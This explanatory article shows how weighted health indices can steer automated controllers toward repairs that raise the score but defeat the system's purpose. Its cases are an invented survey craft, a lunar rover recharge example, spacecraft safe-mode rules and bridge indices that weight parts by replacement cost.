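# Autonomous systems that optimise a health score at the expense of their purpose

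## How a health index is built and why it can reward the wrong repair

A health index combines measurements of several parts of a system into one number that rates its condition. A spacecraft's display might read "92% nominal", where nominal means within the range designers expected for normal operation. A grid company might grade a transformer 7 out of 10. Engineers devised such numbers as summaries for people, but software can act on them too.

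A system's controller is the program, learned or hand-written, that chooses its actions. The controller's objective is the quantity that its designers built or trained it to maximise or minimise. This is distinct from the system's purpose, which is what the system exists to achieve, such as returning data from another planet, serving users or keeping a patient alive. Purposes are often hard to measure while the system is working, so designers give the controller a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. A health index is an obvious candidate because a machine in good condition usually does its job better.

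The link between a health index and the system's purpose can fail when time or money for repairs runs short. A controller that picks the repairs that raise the index most may choose a narrow repair, one that raises the index without restoring the purpose. The problem arises for planetary rovers, bridge maintenance, cloud repair software, network defence, sepsis treatment and the training of language models on checklists. So far the evidence consists of worked examples, simulations and benchmark results, with no confirmed accident in a deployed system.

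### Why engineers use one number at all

The electricity grid shows why such indices are in demand. *Assessment of Different Health Index Aggregation Techniques for Electric Utilities* (Khuntia and Heling, 2023) describes the practice at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. A substation there consists of subsystems called bays, and each bay consists of assets such as circuit breakers and transformers. Asset managers may look after thousands of these assets with a limited budget and an ageing workforce whose knowledge is lost when people leave. They cannot read every inspection record before deciding what to refurbish. A single score per bay lets them compare bays quickly and defend a maintenance budget to a regulator.

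The score is also available early. TenneT calculates an asset's index from its expected lifespan, its age and a factor for its observed condition, all of which are known while the asset still works. The outcome that matters, whether the transformer fails, is known only years later, when it is too late to help. Similarly, the total data returned by a space mission is known only at the end.

Statisticians who rank countries give similar reasons for combining indicators into one number. Their standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and can show progress over time. It also describes a long-running dispute in which some statisticians would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine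 them as arbitrary. The handbook warns that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent.

Khuntia and Heling concede much the same about their own index: each step up from asset to bay to substation loses supporting detail.

### From measurements to a score

*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) divides the choices involved in building a composite index into selecting, measuring, normalising and aggregating indicators. Aggregating includes both weighting and adding, so there are five steps in total.

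The designer first chooses which parts to include in the index, and this choice affects how much each function counts. Suppose a craft has four heaters and one transmitter, and the designer lists every component separately with equal weight. Heating then counts four times as much as communication, though nobody decided that it should. The OECD handbook describes a related effect called double counting, in which two indicators track the same underlying thing and that thing receives the sum of their weights. Anything the designer leaves out because it is awkward to measure receives no weight.

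The measurements also contain errors. In the TenneT data, which cover real equipment at five substations, 18.2% of the assets at one site had a score of 0. Khuntia and Heling read this as a sign of bad data and left the zeros in to show how invalid entries bias the aggregate.

The third step puts every measurement on a common scale, since volts and degrees cannot be added together. A usual method is min-max rescaling:

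h = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the raw reading, x_min the value that counts as worst and x_max the value that counts as best. A battery that is useless at 20 watt-hours, full at 100 and currently at 60 gets h = (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. The handbook uses the lowest and highest values in the data as the ends of the scale, so a single freak reading can distort all the other scores. Design limits would be more natural ends for a machine. With either choice, the formula assumes that health changes in a straight line between the ends. A battery at 0.5 may well run the craft for half as long as a full one, but a transmitter at 0.5 may be too faint to hear.

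Next the designer gives each part a weight. The handbook says that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and that most composite indicators use equal weights. Designers can instead ask experts to divide a hundred points among the parts. The choice of method can matter a lot. In the handbook's running example, an index of countries' technological achievement, patents get 17% of the weight under a statistical method and 9% when people compare indicators in pairs. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with the pairwise weights.

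Engineers have a firmer basis for weights than this, because they can study how equipment fails. Khuntia and Heling tested weights from a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, a standard exercise where experts list the ways each part can fail and how bad the consequences would be. A circuit breaker has a severity of 464 and a surge arrester 128, so the breaker counts about three and a half times as much. At one substation, three bays with few assets had scored low under a simpler average based on expert opinion. Applying the severity weights to the same equipment changed the result completely.

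Finally the designer multiplies each rescaled measurement by its weight and adds up the results:

H = Σ wᵢhᵢ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

H is the health index, hᵢ is the condition of part i on the scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that part's weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so H also lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as a percentage. The OECD handbook calls this weighted sum by far the most widespread linear method, and engineers have adopted it along with the rest of the handbook's procedure. For example, *Resilience by Design* (2026) cites the handbook in proposing a score for sites that charge heavy electric vehicles.

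### Compensation

If part i improves by Δ, the weighted sum H rises by wᵢΔ, whatever state the other parts are in. Gains in one part can therefore offset a loss in another, which is called compensation.

The OECD handbook uses two imaginary countries to show how a high value on one indicator can offset low values on others. Across four equally weighted indicators, one country has the values 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, so the countries get the same composite score, although living conditions in them would be very different. The charging-site score in *Resilience by Design* also allows this kind of offsetting. It adds up points for things like redundancy, connector diversity and payment options, then subtracts a penalty for the fault rate. A site could therefore make up for more frequent faults by accepting more kinds of payment, which wouldn't help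 a driver whose charger is broken.

Giving the vital part a large weight helps less than one would expect. As the handbook explains, a weight in a weighted sum sets how much of one part makes up for a given loss in another, although people think of it as a measure of importance. If the vital part has a large weight, the other parts must improve more to offset its decline, but they can still offset it.

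*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves, for scores that rate document-reading software, that a weighted average can rank a system whose critical part has failed above one whose parts all work. Let w be the critical part's weight in an average of two or more parts, all with positive weights. System A has its critical part at 0 and every other part at 1, so it scores 1 − w. System B has every part at the same middling level b, so it scores b. A therefore outranks B whenever b is below 1 − w. If w is 10%, A scores 90%, and B outranks it only if all of B's parts are above 90%. Raising w narrows the range of b for which A ranks higher but never eliminates it. The paper concludes that a score may rank systems once they have met the safety requirements, but should not decide whether they have met them.

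According to the OECD handbook, a weighted sum is a proper summary only if the indicators are preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which one would trade any two of them does not depend on the levels of the rest. The handbook describes this as a very strong condition that ecosystems probably do not meet, since several acidifying pollutants together harm plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Machines often fail the condition too. For example, a sharper camera is valuable only if the craft can send its pictures home.

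*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), a paper on driver-assistance cameras, argues that a weighted average is insufficient because a single severe fault, such as a blocked lens, can make the camera's view unsafe even when everything else is fine. It multiplies the component scores instead, which is one of several alternatives to averaging.

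### A survey craft with a dead transmitter

An invented example shows what compensation does to a repair schedule. A survey craft has ten parts, each with a weight of 10%. Its purpose is to send data home. The transmitter is dead and stands at 0, four minor parts stand at 0.5, and the other five stand at 1. The index is then

H = 0.1 × (0 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) = 0.1 × 7 = 70%

The controller has four hours for repairs before the survey begins. It could spend all four on the transmitter or fix the four minor parts, which take an hour each. Every repair brings the part's health score back to 1.

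| Plan for the four hours | Points gained | Points per hour | H afterwards | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the transmitter | 10 | 2.5 | 80% | Yes |
| Repair the four minor parts | 20 | 5 | 90% | None |

A controller whose objective is H chooses the second plan. It reports 90%, the highest score available, but the craft returns no data. The sensors are accurate, and the controller has optimised H correctly. The index correctly subtracts ten points for the dead transmitter, but the four narrow repairs together add more than that.

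The column of points per hour shows why the minor repairs are chosen over the transmitter. Both plans use the full four hours, so the plan with the higher total also has the higher rate. Fixing a minor part adds 0.1 × 0.5, or five points, in one hour. Fixing the transmitter adds ten points but takes four hours, which is only 2.5 points per hour. In a real machine, the vital parts may well be slow to fix, and ranking repairs by points per hour would then put those parts at a disadvantage.

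The weight the transmitter needs for the controller to choose it depends on repair times and on how many other parts are broken, and a designer who fixes the weights before launch has to guess both. Let the transmitter's weight be w, with the other nine parts sharing the rest equally. Repairing the transmitter adds w to the index, and the four minor repairs together add 4 × 0.5 × (1 − w)/9, so the transmitter repair adds more only if w is above 2/11, or about 18%. If the transmitter instead takes eight hours to repair, eight hours are available, and eight minor parts stand at 0.5, the threshold rises to 4/13, or about 31%, even though the transmitter matters exactly as much to the mission as before.

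The example relies on a deadline. With another four hours, the original controller would turn to the transmitter, because no other repair would raise the score. But a steady supply of small faults has the same effect as a deadline. If one minor part slips back to 0.5 every hour, a five-point repair is always available, and a controller that chooses repairs by points gained per hour never starts on the transmitter.

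### From display to objective

The same 70% would probably have done no harm on an operator's screen. An operator knows what the craft is for, sees that the transmitter is dead and fixes it, even if another plan would produce a better percentage. The OECD handbook and Khuntia and Heling both assume that someone like this will read the index. The handbook treats composite indices as a way to start a discussion and recommends breaking them down into their components. Khuntia and Heling expect asset managers to weigh risk and other company priorities, which may override a decision based on condition alone. When the index becomes the controller's objective, that override disappears unless somebody builds it in separately.

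Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s. Takeda and Ueda quote a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, for what is now called Goodhart's law: a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In this case, the pattern linked the quantity of money to incomes and interest rates. Economists at the Bank had estimated it from earlier figures. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes an earlier Bank paper that judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

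In 1971 the authorities stopped putting ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their interest rates. They planned to manage credit through market interest rates and calls for "special deposits", which would drain funds from the banks. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains the mechanism. The official index was M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. Under the cartel the gap between loan and deposit rates had never moved, so the equations used to predict money growth had no term for it. Once the banks could compete, they bid up deposit rates and held down loan rates. At times deposit rates rose above loan rates, and companies could profit by borrowing money and depositing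 it again. In the first six banking months of 1973/74, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, while M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to what the equations predicted.

Goodhart judges that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy, although he accepts that there was also a real boom. He adds that the calls for special deposits made matters worse by narrowing the gap further, which encouraged the round trip. This is one participant's recollection, and he supports it with documents from the Bank's files.

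People now tend to quote the law more loosely, as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The original episode supports a narrower claim, that a relationship which held under one set of arrangements can stop holding when those arrangements change. Nobody needed to cheat for this to happen, and most of the companies involved presumably gave no thought to M3. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of a first-person text in Goodhart's voice, adds that across countries the breakdowns seemed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its target. It also describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The blog is a weak source for either point, but its modest description of the law seems right.

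The survey craft fits the narrower version well. Suppose that on earlier missions a high health index went with plenty of returned data, partly because engineers knew what the craft was for and fixed transmitters first. A controller that chooses repairs by their effect on H would not have that habit, so a high index might no longer go with plenty of data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a related situation, in which a prediction rule learns from clean data and people later alter its inputs at a known cost. The controller's equivalent of that cost is repair time.

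A health index can still be a useful objective. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm. On a survey craft whose transmitter works, the controller described above would spend its four hours on the four minor parts, and that would very likely be the right choice.

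## A rover that recharges to full and misses its destination

The survey craft went wrong because its health index let four small repairs outweigh a dead transmitter. A controller can make much the same mistake even when its health score is a single reading. In *Rethinking System Health Management*, Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019) describe a lunar rover whose health is measured only by its battery charge. The rover follows a rule of restoring that charge to nominal, so it may run out of power before it reaches its destination. Balaban and colleagues constructed the example to make an argument about software design, and they do not claim that any real rover has failed this way.

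### The planner and the health manager

In the usual design, as Balaban and colleagues describe it, two programs share control of a vehicle. A mission planner chooses actions that serve the mission, such as driving to a site and taking measurements. A health manager monitors the sensors for faults, meaning any state outside the nominal range. When a reading crosses a limit, the health manager identifies the faulty part and what is wrong with it. Some versions also predict how long the part will last. The health manager then picks a remedy and either recommends it to the planner or sends it straight to the vehicle.

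The split exists largely because engineers separately automated two jobs that human operators once did, with alarms and fault diagnosis on one side and scheduling on the other. The longer journal version of the argument, *Unifying System Health Management and Automated Decision Making* (2019), also by Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer, says that working links between the two sides remain rare. It cites an early exception, the Remote Agent experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, but even there the module that diagnosed a fault passed on only one recommended recovery.

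A health manager of this kind is meant to keep the vehicle able to function, and its standard remedy is to return the faulty part to nominal. The planner handles reaching the destination. If a remedy takes time that the mission needs, the vehicle can miss its destination, as the rover does when it recharges to full.

### The recharge, hour by hour

The rover starts with 500 watt-hours (Wh) in a battery that holds 1,500. Sunlight will last another 12 hours. The rover has to drive four hours to a science site, work there for two hours and then drive another four hours to the next place it can recharge. There is a 50% chance it will have to repeat the science task, which would take two more hours.

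In sunlight the solar panels supply 250 W. Driving uses 300 W, so it drains the battery by 50 Wh an hour, while the science task leaves a surplus of 50 Wh an hour. After dark the panels supply nothing and the rover must also run a 150 W heater, so each hour of driving drains 450 Wh.

The rover can set off at once or first spend four hours charging to full. Each choice has two possible outcomes, depending on whether the science task needs repeating:

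| | Skip the recharge, task done once | Skip the recharge, task repeated | Recharge, task done once | Recharge, task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the start | Hour 0, 500 Wh | Hour 0, 500 Wh | Hour 4, 1,500 Wh | Hour 4, 1,500 Wh |
| Reaches the science site | Hour 4, 300 Wh | Hour 4, 300 Wh | Hour 8, 1,300 Wh | Hour 8, 1,300 Wh |
| Leaves the science site | Hour 6, 400 Wh | Hour 8, 500 Wh | Hour 10, 1,400 Wh | Hour 12, 1,500 Wh |
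| Reaches the next recharge point | Hour 10, 200 Wh | Hour 12, 300 Wh | Hour 14, 400 Wh | Never, 300 Wh short |

A health manager that restores the battery to nominal chooses to recharge. If the task then needs repeating, the rover leaves the science site at hour 12, as the sunlight ends. Its battery is full, so a health display would read 100%. The four-hour drive in the dark takes 1,800 Wh, more than the battery can hold, so the rover stops after three hours and twenty minutes.

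Balaban and colleagues compare the two choices by the rover's average remaining charge across the two outcomes. Skipping the recharge leaves 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 300 = 250 Wh. Recharging leaves 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × (−300) = 50 Wh. A controller that looked ahead to the end of the trip would therefore skip the recharge, and the rover would arrive whether or not it had to repeat the task.

Daylight is the scarce resource. If the task needs repeating, each hour of charging adds 250 Wh to the battery but pushes an hour of the final drive into darkness, which uses an extra 400 Wh, for a net loss of 150 Wh. The rover would have arrived with 300 Wh if it had left at once, so it can charge for at most two hours and still reach its destination.

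Both versions of the paper give the science instruments' consumption as 100 W but then subtract 200 W, perhaps because other equipment draws the rest. The rover fails with either figure. At 100 W, the battery would fill sooner during the science task, but it still couldn't hold more than 1,500 Wh at hour 12, so the rover would again fall 300 Wh short.

Health is a single variable here, so a gain in one part cannot hide a loss in another. Replacing the average in a health index with a product, or with the score of the worst part, would not change this rover's behaviour. The fault lies in treating a full battery as good in itself, without considering how charging it affects the mission.

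The example may make the health manager look worse than it would be in practice. A mission planner would normally track battery charge anyway, as Balaban and colleagues say later in the paper. A planner that knew the drive times and the hour of sunset could reject a recommendation to recharge, so the example works only if the recharge goes ahead without that check. This fairly describes a system whose health manager can command the vehicle directly, but applying it to every system with two programs would be a stretch.

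### The overheating motor

Another example in the same paper is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the planner lacks an action it needs. The rover is on a detour to a valuable science site at the top of a steep hill. The climb takes six hours, the work at the top takes one, and the site will lose sunlight in ten hours. After two hours of climbing, a drive motor has warmed from its nominal 20°C to 60°C. At 80°C it could be permanently damaged.

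A conventional health manager stops the rover until the motor is back at 20°C, which takes an hour. It also marks the motor as faulty and sets a constraint that the rover may drive only on flat ground or downhill, whatever the mission would gain by breaking it. When the planner regains control, the motor is cool but the rover is not allowed to climb the hill, so the planner abandons the detour.

If the health manager also makes predictions, it might estimate that the motor will last one more hour, assuming that the rover keeps climbing without a break. If the planner could schedule cooling stops, the rover could alternate two hours of climbing with one hour of rest and reach the top in 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 hours. The science would take one more hour, leaving an hour to spare.

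### One utility function for the mission and the machine

Balaban and colleagues propose merging the planner and the health manager into a single program, an approach they call health-aware decision making. The merged controller keeps one description of the rover's state, which includes its position and the time as well as its battery charge and motor temperature. It also has one list of actions, so that "drive" and "cool down" compete on the same terms. A utility function, which assigns a number to each state according to how good its likely consequences are, decides between them. The highest utility that the controller can achieve from state s is

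U*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) U*(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets the designer give earlier rewards more weight. Because U* appears on both sides of the equation, the value of an action includes the value of everything the rover can do afterwards. In the recharge example, the controller would work through all four columns of the table to the last row before deciding whether to charge.

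This scheme gives faults no special status. Suppose one rover has an electrical defect that drains its battery and another is healthy but crossing difficult ground. Both are losing charge quickly, so *Rethinking System Health Management* expects them to have similar utilities and plans, probably with more frequent recharging. The controller repairs a part only if doing so raises the rover's expected utility.

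The same approach would help the survey craft with the dead transmitter. If the designer rewards only data that reaches Earth, and the controller's model includes the fact that a dead transmitter sends nothing, then fixing the four minor parts earns no reward, because individual parts have no points for the controller to trade against one another.

However, the utility function still combines many variables into one number, and Balaban and colleagues say that adding separate rewards for different variables is often an effective way to build it. If a designer gave the survey craft a few points for each healthy component, high scores on some variables could again offset low scores on others. Merging the two programs lets the controller weigh a recharge against a deadline, but someone still has to decide how much each is worth.

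In the recharge example, expected remaining charge favours the right choice when the chance of a repeat is 50%, but it favours recharging whenever that chance is below 25%. If the chance is p, skipping the recharge leaves an expected 200 + 100p Wh, and recharging leaves 400 − 700p Wh. At 10%, these are 210 Wh and 330 Wh, so a controller that maximised expected charge would recharge and accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the rover, even though the rover was certain to arrive if it skipped the recharge.

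Something similar happens at the original 50% if the rover can stop charging early. Its expected charge on arrival is then highest, at 350 Wh, after two hours of charging. But if it then has to repeat the task, it reaches the recharge point with no charge left, so even a small delay would strand it.

In both cases, expected charge counts a deficit of 300 Wh as only 300 Wh, although a rover that stops in the dark may never move again. A utility of 1 for arriving and 0 for not arriving would fix this, since skipping the recharge would score higher for any p above zero. But it would also rate an arrival with 1 Wh left the same as one with 300 Wh left, which engineers would reject. A sensible utility needs a heavy penalty for stranding the rover and some credit for reserves, and the size of each is a judgement about the mission. Balaban and colleagues use expected charge to illustrate looking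 ahead and do not recommend it as the objective for a real rover.

Merging the programs also takes more computation, because the controller has to search through more combinations. Suppose the planner and the health manager each have five actions, with none in common, and each looks four steps ahead. Separately they have 5⁴ + 5⁴ = 1,250 sequences to consider, whereas a merged controller has 10⁴ = 10,000. The ratio between the two doubles with every further step. Balaban and colleagues work through this worst case and argue that modern approximate methods, which sample promising sequences rather than checking all of them, make the search manageable.

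Balaban's 2020 Stanford thesis, *Health-aware decision making under uncertainty for complex systems*, develops the idea for an actual mission. It describes SHERPA, a planning tool for NASA's VIPER rover, which is meant to look for water ice near one of the Moon's poles. One of SHERPA's jobs, very close to the recharge example, is to simulate a given route with its science tasks and recommend the recharging schedule with the best chance of a successful traverse. Maximising that chance avoids the weakness of maximising expected charge.

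*SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mission team used the tool to pick a landing site from 88 candidates and to study whether the rover could manage with two solar panels instead of three. The rover kept all three. When something goes wrong in a simulation, the simulated rover responds as a trained operator would be expected to, putting its own safety and the rest of the mission ahead of any single task. People set those priorities and also determine the final plan, which planners can edit. Operators on Earth would also drive the rover. The results support using the method to help human planners, but they come from simulations made before the mission and don't show how a merged controller would behave if it ran a rover alone.

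### Emergencies and safe mode

Balaban and colleagues argue for merging almost everything into one controller, but they want engineers to build emergency response separately. This function protects the vehicle regardless of the effect on the mission. Their main reason for keeping it separate is reliability. Finding the exact best plan for a complex machine with uncertain sensors takes too much computation, so the merged controller has to approximate, often while the vehicle is running. Engineers cannot easily guarantee what plan it will produce or that it will produce one in time. An emergency procedure covers far fewer situations, and engineers can work it out and verify it before launch. It is also less likely to share the main controller's weaknesses because it works differently.

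Emergency response differs from the old health manager in two ways. It takes over from the main controller instead of running alongside it, so the two cannot issue conflicting commands. It also hands control back as soon as the emergency is over, without trying to return every part to nominal first. If a rover's motor reached a dangerous temperature, emergency response might cool it to a safe level and then let the main controller decide whether to wait any longer.

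Spacecraft already have an emergency response of this sort, called safe mode. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes how it works on spacecraft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The spacecraft abandons the command sequence it was running, switches off everything it can do without, and turns to an angle that keeps its temperature safe. It sets up a radio link through an antenna that needs little aiming, then waits for engineers on Earth to find the problem.

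The wait does little harm during most of a long mission. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that Cassini, a probe orbiting Saturn, put itself into safe mode on 2 November 2010 and stopped sending science data. Engineers thought it would probably not be fully operational for a flyby of the moon Titan nine days later, but Cassini had 53 more Titan flybys planned.

To enter orbit around Saturn in 2004, Cassini had to brake with its engine for about 96 minutes. Spaceflight Now reported beforehand that the mission might fail if the burn fell well short of that. Radio signals from Saturn take over an hour to reach Earth, so controllers could not have restarted an interrupted burn in time. A spacecraft that shut itself down to stay healthy could have missed orbit and flown past Saturn undamaged.

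JPL's engineers therefore changed the rules for such events. Morgan, drawing on Cassini's fault protection requirements, writes that the design must ensure that a critical event is completed on time, with "spacecraft safety having lower priority" until it is over. If a fault interrupts an ordinary command sequence, the spacecraft cancels the sequence and does not restart it, but it resumes a critical sequence after dealing with the fault.

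NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* shows that Cassini activated the critical sequence for its arrival eight days ahead. The same entry marks the start of a period of minimal activity, presumably to reduce the risk of something going wrong. NASA's *Significant Event Report for Week Ending 7/9/2004* (2004) records that the sequence finished successfully.

New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto on 14 July 2015, could not go into orbit or turn back for another try. Ten days before the flyby, its main computer became overloaded while receiving a large set of commands and compressing data at the same time. The spacecraft went into safe mode and switched to its backup computer. NASA traced the event to a timing flaw in the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software. According to a mission update reprinted in I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto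 Flyby*, the recovery took three days and the mission lost 30 observations, less than 1% of the science planned for 4 to 16 July.

The same interruption a week later would have covered the flyby itself, but by then the spacecraft would have been in its encounter phase, when it could not enter safe mode, according to The Space Review's report on a 6 July briefing by mission officials. If something went wrong during that phase, it would switch to the backup computer and signal for help while continuing to carry out its commands.

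These cases are better evidence than the rover example that health and mission can conflict, because engineers changed the behaviour of real spacecraft to deal with it. They decided in advance when the mission should come first, without using a utility function. They could do this because they knew when the critical moments would come. For example, NASA (1999) had already given 1 July 2004 as the date when Cassini would begin orbiting Saturn. The rover's critical moment is harder to predict, because whether a full recharge strands it depends on how a science task goes several hours later.

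## Bridge health indices that weight parts by replacement cost

Highway agencies in the United States use a health index to help decide which bridge repairs to pay for. The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) devised the Bridge Health Index to show how much of a bridge's original value remains. The index weights each part by what it would cost to replace, or by an estimate of what its failure would cost. A cheap part can hold up an expensive one, so the index may give very little weight to a part the bridge cannot stand without. The evidence for this problem comes from calculations on real inspection records and includes no confirmed case of a bridge failing because planners followed the index.

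### How the index values a bridge

Inspectors divide a bridge into elements, such as the deck, girders, columns and bearings, and record how much of each element is in each condition state. A national manual adopted in 2013 uses four states: good, fair, poor and severe. *Synthesis of National and International Methodologies Used for Bridge Health Indices* (Chase, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues, 2016), a review for the Federal Highway Administration, gives these states weights of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If 40 metres of a 100-metre girder are good, 30 are fair and 30 are poor, the girder keeps 40 + 20 + 10 = 70% of its value.

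The index adds up these remaining values across the bridge:

BHI = 100 × Σ CEV / Σ TEV

The total element value (TEV) is an element's quantity multiplied by its failure cost per unit. The current element value (CEV) is the same product after applying the condition-state weights. The resulting index is a weighted average in which each element's weight is its share of the bridge's value as new.

Agencies can estimate a failure cost by adding their own expenses to those of road users, such as delays and detours. They can also start from the replacement cost and adjust it for importance. In principle, the first method should give a large weight to any part whose failure would close the bridge. But Chase and colleagues point out that the true cost of a failure is unknown, and that the method values each element without considering its effect on subordinate elements. A column's failure cost may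 therefore leave out the cost of the girders and deck that would fall with it.

### Three columns and a worn deck

Adams and Kang (2009), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Bridge Health Index to Element Failure Costs and Conditions*, studied 221 bridges in Wisconsin and printed the full figures for one of them, inspected in 1996. Multiplying its quantities by the failure costs gives the following values:

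| Element | Value as new | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Girders | $1,303,000 | 38.6% |
| Deck | $1,179,000 | 34.9% |
| Abutments | $421,000 | 12.5% |
| Bearings | $156,000 | 4.6% |
| Railings | $144,000 | 4.3% |
| Pier cap | $101,000 | 3.0% |
| Approach slabs | $46,000 | 1.4% |
| Columns | $26,000 | 0.8% |

The three columns together count for less than a fifth as much as the railings. This results from using minimum failure costs estimated for the Federal Highway Administration, because Wisconsin had none of its own.

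The bridge was in good shape, with an index of 91.2%. Its deck was in the second-best of the five states then used for decks, which has a weight of 0.75, and almost everything else was as new. If the inspector had found all three columns in the worst state, the index would have dropped by only 0.8 points, to 90.4%. Repairing the deck would then have raised it to 99.1%, while replacing the columns would have brought it back to 91.2%. Replacing the columns would have raised the index more than repairing the deck only if each column had a failure cost of over $98,000, more than 11 times the estimate.

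A connection can have even less weight in the index. On some steel bridges, the end of one span hangs from its neighbour by pin-and-hanger assemblies, in which steel plates link a pin in one span to a pin in the other. If a steel bridge worth the same $3.4 million had four of these assemblies at $10,000 each, the failure of one would lower the index by 0.3 points. Repairing a deck like the Wisconsin one would still add almost nine points.

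On 28 June 1983 a pin-and-hanger assembly failed on the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut. A section of the highway fell into the river, and three people died. The collapse happened before California developed the index, but it shows that the failure of a small part can bring down a whole span.

### When the index ranks repairs

Many states have planned bridge work with a program called Pontis. According to Adams and Kang, its fourth release by default measures the benefit of a repair by the change in the index:

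B = ΔBHI × Σ(QₑWₑ) / 100

Qₑ is the quantity of element e and Wₑ is its failure cost, so the formula converts points back into dollars of restored value. By this formula, repairing the deck of the Wisconsin bridge would restore $295,000 of value, and replacing three failed columns would restore $26,000.

Dividing the value a repair restores by its cost doesn't necessarily help. If the weights are replacement costs, replacing a failed part restores as much value as it costs, so the ratio is 1 for both a column and a railing. If a surface treatment costing $100,000 could restore the deck's lost $295,000, its ratio would be almost 3, and a planner that ranked work by this ratio would do the deck first. The survey craft's controller favoured quick repairs for much the same reason.

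An engineer who found three failed columns would close the bridge, whatever its index. Federal rules also require inspectors to rate the deck, superstructure and substructure separately from 0 to 9, and a bridge is classed as structurally deficient if any of them is rated 4 or below. The planning software offers some protection too. In a study for Florida's transportation department, *Implementation of the 2013 AASHTO Manual for Bridge Element Inspection*, Sobanjo and Thompson (2016) found that every element in the worst state had a recommended action, usually replacement. Failed columns would therefore appear among the candidate repairs, though they would still be weighed against other repairs for funding.

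The danger seems greater for parts that are deteriorating but have not yet failed. Restoring the Wisconsin columns from poor to good would raise the index by only half a point, so a planner that maximised the index could put off the work for years.

It is unclear how much the index has influenced spending. Adams and Kang surveyed Pontis users and received 30 replies from at least 17 states. Half of the respondents used the index, and eight of those 15 used it to prioritise projects. When Adams and Kang followed up, they found no threshold or rule that tied a score to a particular action. Federal condition ratings were much more widely used.

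None of these studies recorded which parts a planner left unrepaired when it maximised the index under a budget. The Wisconsin calculation shows what Pontis's default measure of benefit would favour, but not how often an agency has neglected a vital part as a result.

### How much the weights matter

Adams and Kang also tested how errors in the inputs affect the index. They took 1,601 inspection records from the 221 bridges and drew 1,000 random sets of failure costs for each record, with errors of up to 50% in either direction. For bridges with simple spans and an index of 85, the middle 95% of the results spanned 5.9 points. When they varied the recorded condition by up to 50% instead, the results spanned 16.6 points. They concluded that the index reflects a bridge's condition well even if the failure costs are rough estimates.

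That conclusion depends partly on the bridges they chose, whose average index was about 99. If every part of a bridge is in perfect condition, the index is 100% whatever the weights. Adams and Kang found that failure costs matter more as condition worsens, and they warn against relying on the index to rank bridges in poor condition, which are presumably the ones for which the ranking matters most. Errors of 50% are also too small to test the problem with the columns, whose weight would have to rise more than elevenfold.

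### Smart flags

Some dangerous defects don't appear in the element conditions. Inspectors using Pontis record them separately as smart flags, for problems such as fatigue cracks in steel, rust between plates, or scour (the loss of soil around foundations). The software assigns smart flags no repair action and therefore no failure cost, so the standard index excludes them.

Kansas dealt with this by capping the score of the affected part of the bridge. The mildest fatigue flag limits the superstructure's health index to 95, the next to 85 and the worst to 70. If a steel superstructure had the same 39% weight as the Wisconsin girders, the worst flag would take almost 12 points off the bridge's otherwise perfect index, more than the deck repair added. This is an improvement because a crack no longer has to be expensive to affect the score.

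Adams and Kang applied the Kansas rules for deck flags to the Wisconsin bridges. The average index fell from 98.7 to 98.0 for simple spans and from 99.1 to 98.7 for continuous ones. They call the flags' effect considerable, and the differences are statistically significant, but an average drop of less than a point is small. None of the bridges had the most serious deck flags, so the test provides little evidence of how the caps work on a badly damaged bridge.

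The caps still feed into a weighted average. A bridge with the worst fatigue flag could score 88%, and a planner might raise that number by repairing something else. The Kansas rules also have no cap for scour.

### Attempts to find better weights

Florida needed new weights because the successor to Pontis does not use failure costs. Sobanjo and Thompson first tried replacement costs and scaled the results from 0 to 99. Culverts and one expensive type of steel deck had the highest weight, 63. Girders ranged from 17 to 56 and columns from 7 to 31, while joints, bearings and railings received very small weights because they are cheap to replace.

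Florida's prices also show how much the choice of cost data matters. Florida lists a concrete column at $43,122 and a square metre of bare concrete deck at about $725. At these prices, replacing the three failed columns and repairing the deck would each restore about $129,000, if the Wisconsin deck area is in square feet, as the bridge's other dimensions suggest. With the federal failure costs, repairing the deck restored more than 11 times as much as replacing the columns.

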